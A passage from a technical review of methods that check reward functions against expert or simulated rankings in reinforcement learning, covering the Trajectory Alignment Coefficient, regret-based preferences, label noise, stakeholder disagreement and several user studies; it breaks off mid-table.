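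An examiner who insists that no chance of a crash is acceptable violates the continuity axiom, because she prefers staying parked to any gamble between arriving and crashing. Any finite penalty for crashing still makes some risk acceptable. But she presumably drives, which carries some risk of a crash, so this may not be her considered view.

People's actual answers are often less orderly still. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, claims that essentially none of the four conditions hold in this setting. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is worded, and can be circular when the options are complex, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An examiner might respond differently to "a 90% chance of arriving safely" and "a 10% chance of a crash", although these describe the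 same gamble. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* replies to such findings by distinguishing a person's goal from their behaviour, and assumes that the goal can be stated rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't much help the engineer, who has only the examiner's answers. He can at least ask about important gambles more than once, in different words.

### Some pairs matter more than others

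Even when a ranking is correct and complete, the coefficient can be a misleading summary of how well a reward function matches it. Suppose the examiner ranks 12 drives: ten good ones, a parked car and a crash. Of the 66 pairs, 45 compare two good drives, 20 compare a good drive with one of the others, and only one compares the parked car with the crash. A reward function whose only error is swapping two neighbouring good drives scores 64/66, or 0.97, and so does one whose only error is ranking the crash above the parked car.

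The choice of drives therefore implicitly determines how much each comparison counts. Adding more good drives makes the comparison between parking and crashing count for even less, although it is no less important.

One remedy is to weight the pairs by importance. If there are no ties, the score is then the total weight of the matching pairs minus that of the reversed pairs, divided by the total weight of all the pairs. If each of the 11 pairs that involve the crash has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the function that swaps two good drives scores 0.99 and the one that favours the crash scores 0.88. If instead only the pair of crash and parked car has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1, the scores are 0.98 and 0.53. The function that favours the crash sensibly scores lower both times, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the weights, and having to choose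 such numbers is part of the problem that ranking was supposed to avoid.

The expert could instead say how strongly she holds each preference. Lambert describes scales for comparing chatbot answers, including a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". He says almost everyone then reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" for training. An engineer could instead weight each comparison by its rating, though one expert may say "much better" where another would say "better".

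The engineer can use gambles to compare the sizes of two preferences without such a scale. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that A beats B by exactly as much as C beats D when a coin toss between A and D is as good as a coin toss between B and C. To compare the gap between the two best drives with the gap between parking and crashing, the engineer can ask the examiner to choose between two coin tosses. One gives the best drive or a crash, and the other gives the second-best drive or a parked car. If she chooses the toss without the crash, as almost anyone would, the gap between parking and crashing is larger for her than the gap between the two best drives. But the 66 pairs can be paired in 2,145 ways, which is too many to ask about.

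Serious faults are probably simpler to handle without averaging. The engineer can list the pairs that a reward function must never reverse, reject every candidate that reverses any of them, and use the coefficient to choose among the rest.

### What people judge when they compare

Comparing the expert's ranking with the ranking by return makes sense only if she judges behaviour by something like its total reward. She may instead be judging how well the car was driven.

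Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car begins in danger and escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward slightly, and nothing has happened yet in the first clip, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher total reward. Most viewers would presumably choose the escape.

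The researchers propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Where chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (rewards during the clip + V*(end)),

where V*(s) is the highest return that the agent could obtain from state s onwards. Suppose a safe position is worth 10, an unavoidable crash is worth −50 and the scrape costs 1. The car that drives towards the wall starts at 10, earns nothing and ends at −50, so its regret is 60. The escaping car starts at 9, because the best it can do is take the scrape and then continue safely. It loses 1 and ends at 10, so its regret is 0.

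When chance affects the outcome, regret depends on the quality of each decision rather than on how it turned out. An examiner would still fail a driver who ran a red light, even if he arrived early.

Knox and colleagues then ask what a learner could recover from an unlimited number of comparisons that covered every possible pair of clips. If people compare by regret, the learner can always recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. This is because a clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the clips at the top of the order show which actions are best.

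If people compare by total reward, there is no such guarantee. The choice between winning 9 and winning 11 is one counterexample. Another is adding a constant to every step's reward, which changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But adding 2 can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1, and the agent then does best by never reaching its goal. Comparing complete trajectories of different lengths can reveal this fault, so the fault matters more when learning from short clips than when choosing the coefficient.

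The researchers also tested the two models on people. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. They then compared pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these better, with an average cross-entropy of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These figures correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The improvement is real but small, and neither model predicts individual choices well.

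A more persuasive result is that, among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from. With larger sets, rewards learned with either model did so every time.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is plausible for a driving examiner but less so for a novice. Applying the model to the coefficient also takes a lot of computation, because the engineer would need V* for every candidate reward function, and finding each V* means solving the task again. Knox and colleagues approximate V* using a set of policies prepared in advance.

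The engineer can often avoid the problem by choosing suitable recordings. If two complete drives start in the same state and involve no chance, V*(start) is the same for both and nothing remains to be gained at the end, so the drive with the higher return also has the lower regret. Hungry-Thirsty doesn't quite meet these conditions, because its episodes stop at a fixed time and the agent becomes thirsty at random, which means it can score well through luck.

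Comparing policies also helps. Over complete episodes from the same start, a policy's expected return equals V*(start) minus its expected regret, so both models rank policies in the same order. An examiner who watches 20 drives by each policy is less likely to reward luck than one who watches a single drive. Telling her what to judge would also help. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design influences which they judge.

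### Random errors and blind spots

Even an expert who judges the right thing sometimes chooses the wrong drive. Muslimani and colleagues prove that Soft-TAC, the smooth version of the coefficient, can tolerate many such mistakes.

For a single pair, as α (the steepness of the curve) grows, the loss approaches 0 if the reward function agrees with the label and 2 if it disagrees. If the examiner mislabels the pair 30% of the time, a reward function that orders it correctly has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and one that reverses it has 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The correct order has the lower expected loss as long as the error rate is below one half.

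The theorem extends this to every pair at once. The error rate may be higher for close calls than for easy ones, but it must stay below one half for each pair. At least one of the available reward functions must also order every pair correctly. Under these conditions, and in the limit of large α, the reward function that is best for the noisy labels is also best for the correct ones.

A practitioner with eight weights to set may not have a perfect reward function available, and then noise can change the winner. Suppose candidate A misorders 40% of the pairs, all of them close calls that the examiner mislabels 40% of the time. Candidate B misorders a different 30%, all of them obvious pairs that she never mislabels. With correct labels, A's average loss is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, so B wins. With her actual labels, the expected losses are 0.48 and 0.92, so A wins. (A may well be the better choice,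 since its faults are all close calls, but the theorem does not cover this case.)

The theorem also concerns expected loss, which is an average over unlimited data. A ranking of 12 drives gives only one judgement per pair, and these judgements are not independent. If the examiner misplaces one drive, she can reverse up to 11 pairs.

A consistent blind spot is a more serious problem. For example, an examiner cannot judge comfort from video. Suppose that when two drives differ mainly in comfort, she chooses the faster, rougher one 80% of the time, while the passengers would have chosen the smoother one. A reward function that prefers the smoother drive then has an expected loss of 1.6, compared with 0.4 for one that prefers the rougher drive. More rankings from the same examiner would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong reward function.

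Her overall accuracy may still be high. If comfort decides 10% of the pairs and she labels all the others correctly, she is wrong on only 8% of the total. But the theorem's condition applies to each pair, and she fails it on every pair that comfort decides.

The engineer cannot detect this by asking the examiner to repeat the ranking, because she will make the same mistake again. He needs evidence from a different position, such as ratings from passengers or readings from an accelerometer. If these differ from her ranking mostly on one kind of drive, the cause is probably not random error.

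### Whose values the ranking represents

So far, an error has meant a difference between the label and the correct answer, which assumes that a correct answer exists and belongs to somebody.

In the simplest failure, an examiner's ranking does not express her own beliefs. She may follow the firm's written instructions, or rank as she thinks the firm would like. Lambert lists as an open question whether people who label data follow their instructions or their own values. He also cites two economists who doubted that choices reveal values directly. Amartya Sen argued that choice and preference are different, and Albert Hirschman pointed out that people have preferences about their preferences. For example, an examiner may enjoy fast driving but wish she didn't. Asking for her reasons could expose some of these conflicts, but the coefficient uses only her final ranking.

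Even a sincere and well-informed expert may not be the person the taxi affects. Her expertise helps her predict that a manoeuvre will cause a crash, but it does not entitle her to decide how much delay passengers should accept to give cyclists more room. In their review of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues note that the people with a stake in a car, and the weight each deserves, can vary between manufacturers and regions, and even between settings for the same car. They suggest that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the setting as an input.

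An engineer can start by collecting separate rankings from passengers, cyclists and the examiner, and calculating a coefficient for each. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 with the three groups, and another scores 0.6 with all of them. Both average 0.6, but the separate scores show that the first candidate does no better than guessing for one group.

Combining the rankings into a single order may be impossible. Suppose three people rank a fast drive, a smooth drive and a drive that leaves plenty of room for cyclists:

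| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Fast | Smooth | Roomy |
| Examiner | Smooth | Roomy | Fast |
| Cyclist | Roomy | Fast | Smooth |

Two of the three people prefer fast to smooth, two prefer smooth to roomy, and two prefer roomy to fast. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No reward function can match all three majority preferences, just as none can match a single expert whose preferences are not transitive. Averaging the coefficients doesn't settle the choice either. A reward function that copies one person's ranking has a coefficient of 1 with that ranking and −0.33 with each of the others, so all three such functions average 0.11.

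Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of basic fairness conditions. If people also ranked gambles, the engineer would learn how strong each person's preferences are and could try adding up their values. But each person's scale has an arbitrary unit. Multiplying the cyclist's values by 100 leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her values dominate almost every total, so somebody still has to choose how to compare one person's units with another's.

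Many methods avoid the question by pooling everyone's choices and treating disagreement as noise. If nine passengers prefer a close, quick pass and one cyclist prefers a wide one, the pooled labels look like those of a single person with a 10% error rate. The Soft-TAC theorem shows that a method that tolerates noise will then disregard the cyclist. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work, and do so again in their 2026 paper.

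In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) start from an existing policy and each user's ranking of sample behaviours, and look for changes that leave no user worse off. A new policy stochastically dominates the old one for a user if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. Suppose a user ranks a taxi arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. This ranking does not specify how bad a crash is. If the existing policy arrives on 80% of trips, stays parked on 10% and crashes on 10%, replacing the crashes with parked cars is an improvement whether a crash is worth −50 or −1000. Replacing the parked cars with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing is an improvement at −50 but not at −1000, so that policy does not stochastically dominate the old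 one.

With several users, the method shifts probability from one behaviour to another only when everyone ranks the new behaviour at least as high. It would shift probability from crashes to the fast, smooth and roomy drives, but not among those three. The program goes through the users in random order, moves probability towards each one's favourite from behaviours that everybody ranks lower, and trains the policy to match the result, without having to estimate a reward function.

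Farajzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two rankers both preferred short routes, but only one wanted to avoid certain grey regions. The comparison methods were a policy trained on a weighted mixture of the rankers' true rewards, and a self-play method that learns directly from their pairwise preferences. The gains below are in standard deviations of the original policy's reward:

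| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Equal mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| Self-play | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

Only stochastic dominance improved the results for both rankers, but its gain on the equal mixture was much smaller than self-play's. The test had only two rankers, who agreed about short routes. With a larger group, there would probably be fewer changes that everyone accepted.

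The method also protects whatever the original policy gives each user. If the existing taxi passes cyclists too closely and passengers like the time this saves, the taxi would continue to do so, because slower, wider passes would make the passengers worse off.

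## Experiments in which a metric plays the expert

Ranking by formula avoids several of the difficulties with human rankings, because a formula always puts the same two drives in the same order and there are no conflicting opinions to reconcile. Researchers testing a method for using rankings therefore often take a task with an agreed metric, rank trajectories by that metric, and treat the result as an expert's ranking. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) describe such synthetic preferences as standard in research on learning from preferences.

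A program can label all 719,400 pairs among 1,200 trajectories this way in moments, whereas an examiner who spent ten seconds on each pair would need about 2,000 hours. Another laboratory can also regenerate the labels exactly, or rerun the experiment with one thing changed, such as the number of trajectories or the share of wrong labels.

Simulated labels also make a reward function easier to check. When it disagrees with an examiner's ranking, either may be wrong. With a ranking from a known formula, researchers can compare the reward function with the formula on as many new trajectories as they like, and can also use the formula to score the trained agents. These checks work only because the researchers treat the formula as correct by definition.

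### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

Hungry-Thirsty, the four-by-four grid from the 2025 user study, is a modified version of a task that Singh, Lewis and Barto published in 2009. At each step, the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. *LiveTune* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues, 2024), a paper on changing a program's settings while it runs, describes a version with obstacles between some of the squares.

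The metric's maximum is 200 steps without hunger, but the best possible policy averages about 96 because the agent has to keep walking back to the water.

A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They are given here in the order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The list (0, 0, 1, 1) reproduces the metric. Specialists have found it hard to choose the four numbers well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used the grid to study how practitioners design rewards. The two faults listed in the paper's subtitle are overfitting and invalid task specifications. Overfitting happens when a designer adjusts a reward function to suit one learning algorithm or one version of the environment, so that it may fail with others. An invalid specification rewards the wrong behaviour,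 so better learning doesn't help. According to Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, poor reward functions in Booth and colleagues' experiments often came from mistaken assumptions about where the food and water lay in relation to each other.

The list (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5) shows how this can happen. An agent that stands at the water and drinks at every step is always hungry but never thirsty, so it collects 1.5 per step without ever eating. Yet the reward for each state looks sensible on its own, because being both hungry and thirsty is worst and being neither is best.

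Whether the agent earns more by eating than by staying at the water depends on how far apart the food and water are. Once the agent reaches the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 50. If the water is three moves away, the agent loses 15 on the thirsty walk back, then earns 6 from the drink and the return walk. The total is 41 over 17 steps, or 2.4 per step, so eating is better. If the food and water are in opposite corners, six moves apart, the total is 50 − 30 + 10.5 = 30.5 over 23 steps, or 1.3 per step, and staying at the water is better. These figures ignore obstacles and the chance of becoming thirsty on the way to the food, both of which make eating less attractive. A designer who pictured the two squares close together could easily miss the problem.

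When Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on this list, the agents averaged only 1.2 steps without hunger. Changing the 1.5 to 0 raised the average to 31.6.

### Choosing between two reward functions

Those two lists were one of the pairs in the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, who tested whether the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient helps practitioners choose a reward function. They recruited 11 self-described reinforcement learning practitioners. All had done research in the field, and about a quarter had used reinforcement learning in professional work.

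Participants read a description of the grid and took a short quiz, and most also played the game themselves. The researchers then showed them the supposed expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. Participants compared two reward functions at a time and chose the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. The candidates came from a public collection of 31 reward functions that Booth and colleagues had gathered from people, along with rescaled versions of them.

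Each participant made four choices under each of three conditions. In the control condition, they saw the two lists of numbers and could return to the clips. In the second, they also saw each function's coefficient. In the third, they saw the coefficient and a plot with a line joining each trajectory's place in the expert's ranking to its place under the reward function. Crossed lines showed where the two rankings disagreed.

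A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the metric than agents trained on the other one. The researchers looked at both final performance and performance over all of training. They measured workload on a scale from 1 to 7, using a modified version of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

| | Reward functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
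|---|---|---|---|
| Better function chosen | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Mean time (presumably seconds) | 661 | 334 | 393 |

Both versions of the coefficient improved the choices and reduced the workload by statistically significant amounts. The paper's headline figure of a 41% increase in success is relative; the absolute gain is at least 28 percentage points.

The time savings look large but were not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. For the coefficient alone, the p-value was 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test but not the stricter one needed here. With the plot, it was 0.07. Times also varied a lot between people. Six participants spent longest in the control condition and still chose worse there. Three others made no mistakes without the coefficient, and took longer when they also had the plot.

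About half the participants did no better than guessing when they had only the numbers. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Most preferred having the coefficient and the plot together, partly because the plot showed which trajectories were out of order. Two participants' least favourite of the three conditions was the coefficient alone, because it left out that detail.

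The choices in this study were in one respect easier than those a practitioner usually faces. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse reward function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while those trained with the better one averaged between 30 and 52. The other pair was close, at 39 and 31. So the results show that the coefficient helps people avoid reward functions that fail almost completely. They provide much less evidence about choosing between two that both work fairly well, which is the choice the taxi firm's engineer would face after discarding the obvious failures.

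Even the better functions often failed to train a good agent, a kind of failure the coefficient cannot detect. The function (−5, 0, 3.25, 5) averaged 31.6, with a standard deviation of 43 across the training runs. A function that multiplies the metric by 10 averaged 49.7, about half of what the best policy achieves.

### How many trajectories the expert must rank

If 12 trajectories are too few, a reward function might score well only because of a lucky sample. Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 54 reward functions, the 31 in the public collection plus 23 additions and variants. They ranked 1,200 trajectories by the metric and calculated every function's coefficient. Then they repeated the calculation with smaller samples, drawing 50 of each size, and measured how well the two sets of scores agreed, again using Kendall's tau.

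| Trajectories in the sample | Average correlation with the 1,200-trajectory scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that the small and large samples put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order. If the large sample's order is correct, a practitioner who used 12 trajectories would therefore pick the wrong function in about one of every 12 comparisons. With 25 trajectories, this falls to about one in 29. The correlation also varies less from sample to sample, which matters to someone who will draw only one. With 12 trajectories, a sample one standard deviation below average has a correlation of about 0.72, which means one error in every seven comparisons.

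For the taxi firm, 25 drives looks like a better target than 12, although it raises the number of pairs from 66 to 300. The examiner could sort the drives into order and derive the pairs from that, so she would not have to judge each pair separately.

These figures may be optimistic for a task like driving. Hungry-Thirsty has few ways to go wrong, and a simulated expert makes no mistakes. Sorting the runs by the metric before sampling also guaranteed variety, but an engineer who asks for a ranking because he has no good metric cannot sort them this way.

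### The same metric on both sides

The selection study used the same metric to reward the agents that generated the trajectories, sort the trajectories into groups, produce the "expert" ranking, and judge which choices were right. The study therefore could not have revealed a fault in the metric.

The experiment could still have failed if participants had ignored or misunderstood the coefficient, or if a reward function that ordered 12 old trajectories correctly had trained a bad agent. Neither happened very often, so the information in a ranking can influence which reward function a practitioner chooses and, through that choice, how a new agent behaves. The experiment doesn't show that the ranking reflects what anybody values, because the result would have been equally good if the metric had counted something pointless.

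Suppose a real expert cares about thirst as well as hunger. She gives a trajectory one point for each step without hunger and subtracts a quarter of a point for each thirsty step. In one trajectory, the agent spends 74 steps without hunger but is thirsty for 90. In another, it spends 68 steps without hunger and is thirsty for only 30. The metric ranks the first trajectory higher, by 74 to 68, but the expert ranks the second higher, by 60.5 to 51.5.

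If she agrees with the metric on the other 65 pairs, and there are no ties, a reward function that ranks as the metric does has a coefficient of 64/66, or 0.97, with her ranking. The list (−0.25, 0, 0.75, 1) matches her ranking completely, so its coefficient is 1. If she had supplied the ranking, the coefficient would have steered participants towards that list. But the study would have judged their choice by the number of steps without hunger, so it would have counted the choice as a mistake if an agent trained with that list ate slightly less.

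In this case, the two agents would probably behave alike, because an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. But suppose the expert dislikes thirst more strongly and deducts two points for each thirsty step, and that the best eater is free of hunger for 96 steps and thirsty for 50. She would score it at 96 − 100 = −4. An agent that stands at the water and drinks scores 0, so she prefers it. A reward function that keeps the agent at the water, which counts as a failure in the study, would be the right choice for her.

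The task does not determine which expert is correct. The designers defined success as avoiding hunger, which is reasonable for a toy problem. In driving, as the disengagement figures show, a convenient metric can leave out most of what stakeholders care about. An experiment that ranked drives by miles per disengagement, and then judged the trained car by the same metric, could produce excellent results even if passengers hated the car.

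A researcher could avoid this circularity by using a metric for only one of the jobs. For example, people could rank the trajectories and the metric could judge the trained agents, or the metric could rank the trajectories and people could judge the agents. In either design, a disagreement between people and the metric would show up in the results.

### Fast, aggressive and timid racing

In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues switched to the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and learned reward weights from preferences instead of choosing between finished reward functions. They compared Soft-TAC, the smooth version of the coefficient, with the standard cross-entropy loss and with the game agents' default reward function.

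The goal in the first experiment was speed. The researchers took 56 solo runs by the game's built-in drivers and used lap time to judge which of two runs was better, which gave 1,429 pairs. Each method learned a single weight from these pairs, for progress along the track. The researchers then trained new agents with the learned rewards and tested them in all 552 of the game's cars.

| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default |
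|---|---|---|---|
| Average lap time (seconds) | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| Lap time relative to the built-in driver | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Incomplete laps | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

Lap-time labels therefore produced faster laps with Soft-TAC, but with cross-entropy they produced agents slightly slower than the default. As in the Hungry-Thirsty study, the researchers used one metric both to generate the preferences and to evaluate the result. They also used it to help choose which agents to test, saving policies throughout training and reporting the fastest. They did this for all three reward functions, so the comparison is fair, but the reported lap times are better than a typical saved policy would achieve.

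Lap time is also an indirect measure of driving, because it depends on the car. The runs came from 19 cars, chosen to range from slow to fast. If the runs were spread evenly, only about 55 of the possible pairs compared two runs in the same car. Most of the labels would then have reflected the speed of the car at least as much as the skill of the driver. A human judge asked who drove faster might have made some allowance for the car. The influence of the car did little harm here because the researchers wanted speed and had only the weight on progress to learn. With more weights, an algorithm might have learned to reward something that fast cars do however they are driven.

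The other experiments aimed to produce aggressive and timid driving in races against 19 opponents. In these, a metric only partly played the expert, because domain experts ranked the races from videos, without seeing any statistics. But the researchers had defined aggressive driving as having more collisions and more departures from the track, which may also lead to more attempts to overtake. They judged the trained agents by counts of these events, so the experts were estimating roughly what the researchers later counted.

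The table gives the results for agents trained to be aggressive. Each started last, and a final place of 0 means first.

| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 24.1 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| Departures from the track | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Final place | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.0 |

Soft-TAC agents left the track significantly more often than the default or cross-entropy agents. They also had significantly more collisions than the default agents, though the difference from the cross-entropy agents could be due to chance. They did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better places.

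The missing overtakes are surprising, because Soft-TAC had raised the weight on overtaking from the default of 0.5 to about 2.7 and reduced the collision penalty almost to zero. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that heavy contact caused spins and that leaving the track slowed the car, which cancelled out any advantage. An agent also receives some overtaking reward for gaining ground on nearby cars, whether or not it passes them.

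A racing coach who asked for aggression might be disappointed with these agents, which collided without gaining places. She would probably want a driver who attacks gaps and gains places, and would accept occasional collisions as a consequence. The agents were aggressive by the study's definition, since two of its indicators went up, but the researchers chose that definition and it may not match the coach's.

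The timid agents fit their label better. Compared with the default, Soft-TAC reduced collisions from 4.4 to 1.0, departures from the track from 2.5 to 0.6, and overtaking attempts from 2.7 to 1.3. The agents also finished about one place lower.

Some of this comes from how the researchers chose which policies to test. For the timid comparison, they kept only the saved policies with the fewest overtaking attempts. Agents trained with the same default reward function averaged 9.3 collisions in the aggressive comparison and 4.4 in the timid one. The choice of policies probably explains most of that gap.

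For speed, the functions learned with Soft-TAC had coefficients of about 0.97 and those learned with cross-entropy 0.965, although the two methods' agents were seven seconds apart per lap. Both sets of functions put nearly all the recorded runs in the right order, but the larger weight on progress led new agents to give up more of everything else to go faster.

For timid driving, the coefficients were negative (about −0.27 for Soft-TAC and −0.32 for cross-entropy), yet the agents drove timidly. The researchers let the algorithm adjust only the weights for overtaking and collisions, and the fixed weights may have favoured bolder races whatever values it gave those two.

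In all three experiments, the method with the higher coefficient produced, or at least tended to produce, agents closer to the intended style. The coefficient therefore ranked the two methods correctly, but its value was a poor guide to how the agents would behave. For example, rejecting every reward function with a negative coefficient would have ruled out the one that produced the most timid drivers.

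### Labels from a known reward or a language model

EARS, a method introduced in September 2026 in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, uses neither the recordings nor a human expert. It is meant for tasks where running a bad policy would be dangerous or expensive. The paper tests it on three simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a person with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway.

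The method first produces a list of features. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what someone might care about in the task. They keep the concerns that the available data can measure and write a short program for each feature. For the pandemic, the features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the severity of the restrictions. The model also guesses a plausible range for each feature's total over an episode.

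EARS then generates artificial trajectories, each a list of randomly drawn feature totals. A labeller compares two lists at a time, which differ in at most two features to keep the comparison simple. The program chooses the pairs on which the reward functions consistent with earlier answers disagree most. After 1,000 or 2,000 answers, it has a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum of the totals is the reward function.

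The experiments used no human labels. In one set, a known reward function supplied the labels, either without errors or with errors that were more common in close comparisons. The researchers set the error rate so that the labels would agree with the known reward about 90% of the time on their test trajectories. In the other set, a language model supplied the labels after reading a description of the objectives. In both sets, the researchers scored the learned reward by the coefficient between it and the known reward over 500 simulated trajectories.

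They also asked a language model to write a reward function directly. The table compares the approaches on four of the six known rewards. The simulated labels contain errors, and the language model had a detailed description both when it labelled pairs and when it wrote the function.

| Task and known reward | EARS, simulated labels | EARS, language-model labels | Written directly |
|---|---|---|---|
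| Pandemic: illness, severity and stability of restrictions | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Insulin: health risk | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Insulin: financial cost | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Motorway: average speed | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

EARS did much better where the directly written function was poor, and slightly worse where it was already good. Average speed is a simple objective that a model can write down exactly from a description. A mixture of aims is harder because the model has to choose the weights, and comparing cases seems to help with that. But language-model labels were not always good enough. On another version of the pandemic reward, which adds a penalty for tightening restrictions when few people are infected, EARS scored 0.73 with simulated labels and only 0.32 with language-model labels.

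The choice of features mattered. When the researchers skipped the language models' discussion and invented trajectories from the simulator's raw measurements, the score on the insulin task fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for health risk and from 0.71 to 0.07 for cost. Many of the raw measurements have nothing to do with the objective, and the program wasted questions on them.

Two features of the experiments may make the scores too favourable. The known reward scores individual steps, but an invented trajectory has only totals. The researchers therefore labelled invented trajectories with a substitute function, which they fitted to reproduce the known reward's order as well as possible from totals alone. They fitted it to the same 500 trajectories they later used as the test, so the simulated labels contained some information about the test ranking.

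The language model's description also came from the known reward. For the detailed version, the researchers had another language model explain the reward's code in words, including how much of one thing was worth how much of another. They acknowledge that a stakeholder probably could not be so specific, and also tested a vaguer description that a careful person might write. EARS still scored 0.85 on insulin health risk and 0.89 on cost with the vaguer version, but that description also came from a summary of the known reward. A real stakeholder has no formula to summarise and may leave out an aim that she takes for granted.

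A known reward can be a poor statement of what people want. The cost formula for insulin assigns a cost to each dose and each reading of dangerously low blood sugar, and an enormous penalty if the patient dies, but no cost to high blood sugar. A patient who survives with dangerously high blood sugar and receives no insulin therefore has a cost of zero. EARS matched this formula with a score of 0.95, so it would presumably rank that patient's treatment near the top. The method succeeded at recovering a hidden objective, but a doctor would almost certainly rank the same trajectories differently.

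The paper leaves tests with human labellers to future work, and it is unclear how people would handle invented trajectories. Because the program draws each total separately, a trajectory may combine things that could never happen together, such as almost no restrictions and almost no illness in the middle of a severe outbreak. A formula can score that combination like any other, but a public health official might reasonably refuse to compare it with anything, or might quietly imagine an explanation for it and judge that instead.

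## Experiments in which people supply the ranking

When a person supplies the ranking, a reward function can match it and still do badly on the task's metric, or match it poorly and do well. Both happened in the 2026 Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, which tested whether the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient helps practitioners who have to find the reward weights themselves instead of choosing between two finished reward functions.

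### Tuning the lander's reward

The lander starts near the top of the screen, and the agent controls its main engine and side engines. The reward function is a weighted sum of eight features. Four measure how much the lander's distance to the pad, speed, tilt and number of legs touching the ground change from one step to the next. Two show whether the main and side engines are firing, and two mark a crash or a safe landing.

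The domain expert, one of the researchers, judged the 148 pairs of video clips without seeing rewards or other numbers, and knew that the objective was to land accurately. The expert preferred the faster of two landings on the pad, and preferred a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash, because the hover wasted fuel.

The researchers then recruited 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates and assigned them at random to two groups. Participants watched 15 of the pairs and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After every change, both groups saw the return of each clip in every pair, and one group also saw the coefficient. The researchers trained agents on each participant's final weights and counted the share of test flights that touched down with at least one leg on the pad.

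| | Returns only | Returns and coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Landing-pad success | 20% | 63% |
| Workload score | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The differences in success (p = 0.042) and workload (p = 0.018) were statistically significant. Both groups knew the expert's choices and could check them against the returns, so the study measured the benefit of a running score, not the benefit of having an expert. Participants without the score had to compare 15 pairs of numbers after every change and remember how many had matched before, so it is plausible that the score reduced workload. But it did not shorten the work much, and one person in each group made more than 80 adjustments.

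The result for success is less secure. In the group without the coefficient, four people scored 0% and the fifth scored 99%. One more success like that would have doubled the group's average to 40%. The p-value also comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.083.

The group with the coefficient had slightly more experience of reward design (5.8 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale). Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.79 and conclude that experience is unlikely to explain the results. But that figure appears to come from a one-sided test of whether the group with the coefficient had less experience. Testing whether it had more would give about 0.21, which is still weak evidence of a difference, but with groups of only five and six, the test could easily miss a real one.

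### Whether a higher coefficient meant better landings

Muslimani and colleagues list every participant's final weights and results, so readers can check whether the coefficient predicted success. The table orders the 11 reward functions by coefficient.

| Coefficient | Could the participant see it? | Landing-pad success | Adjustments |
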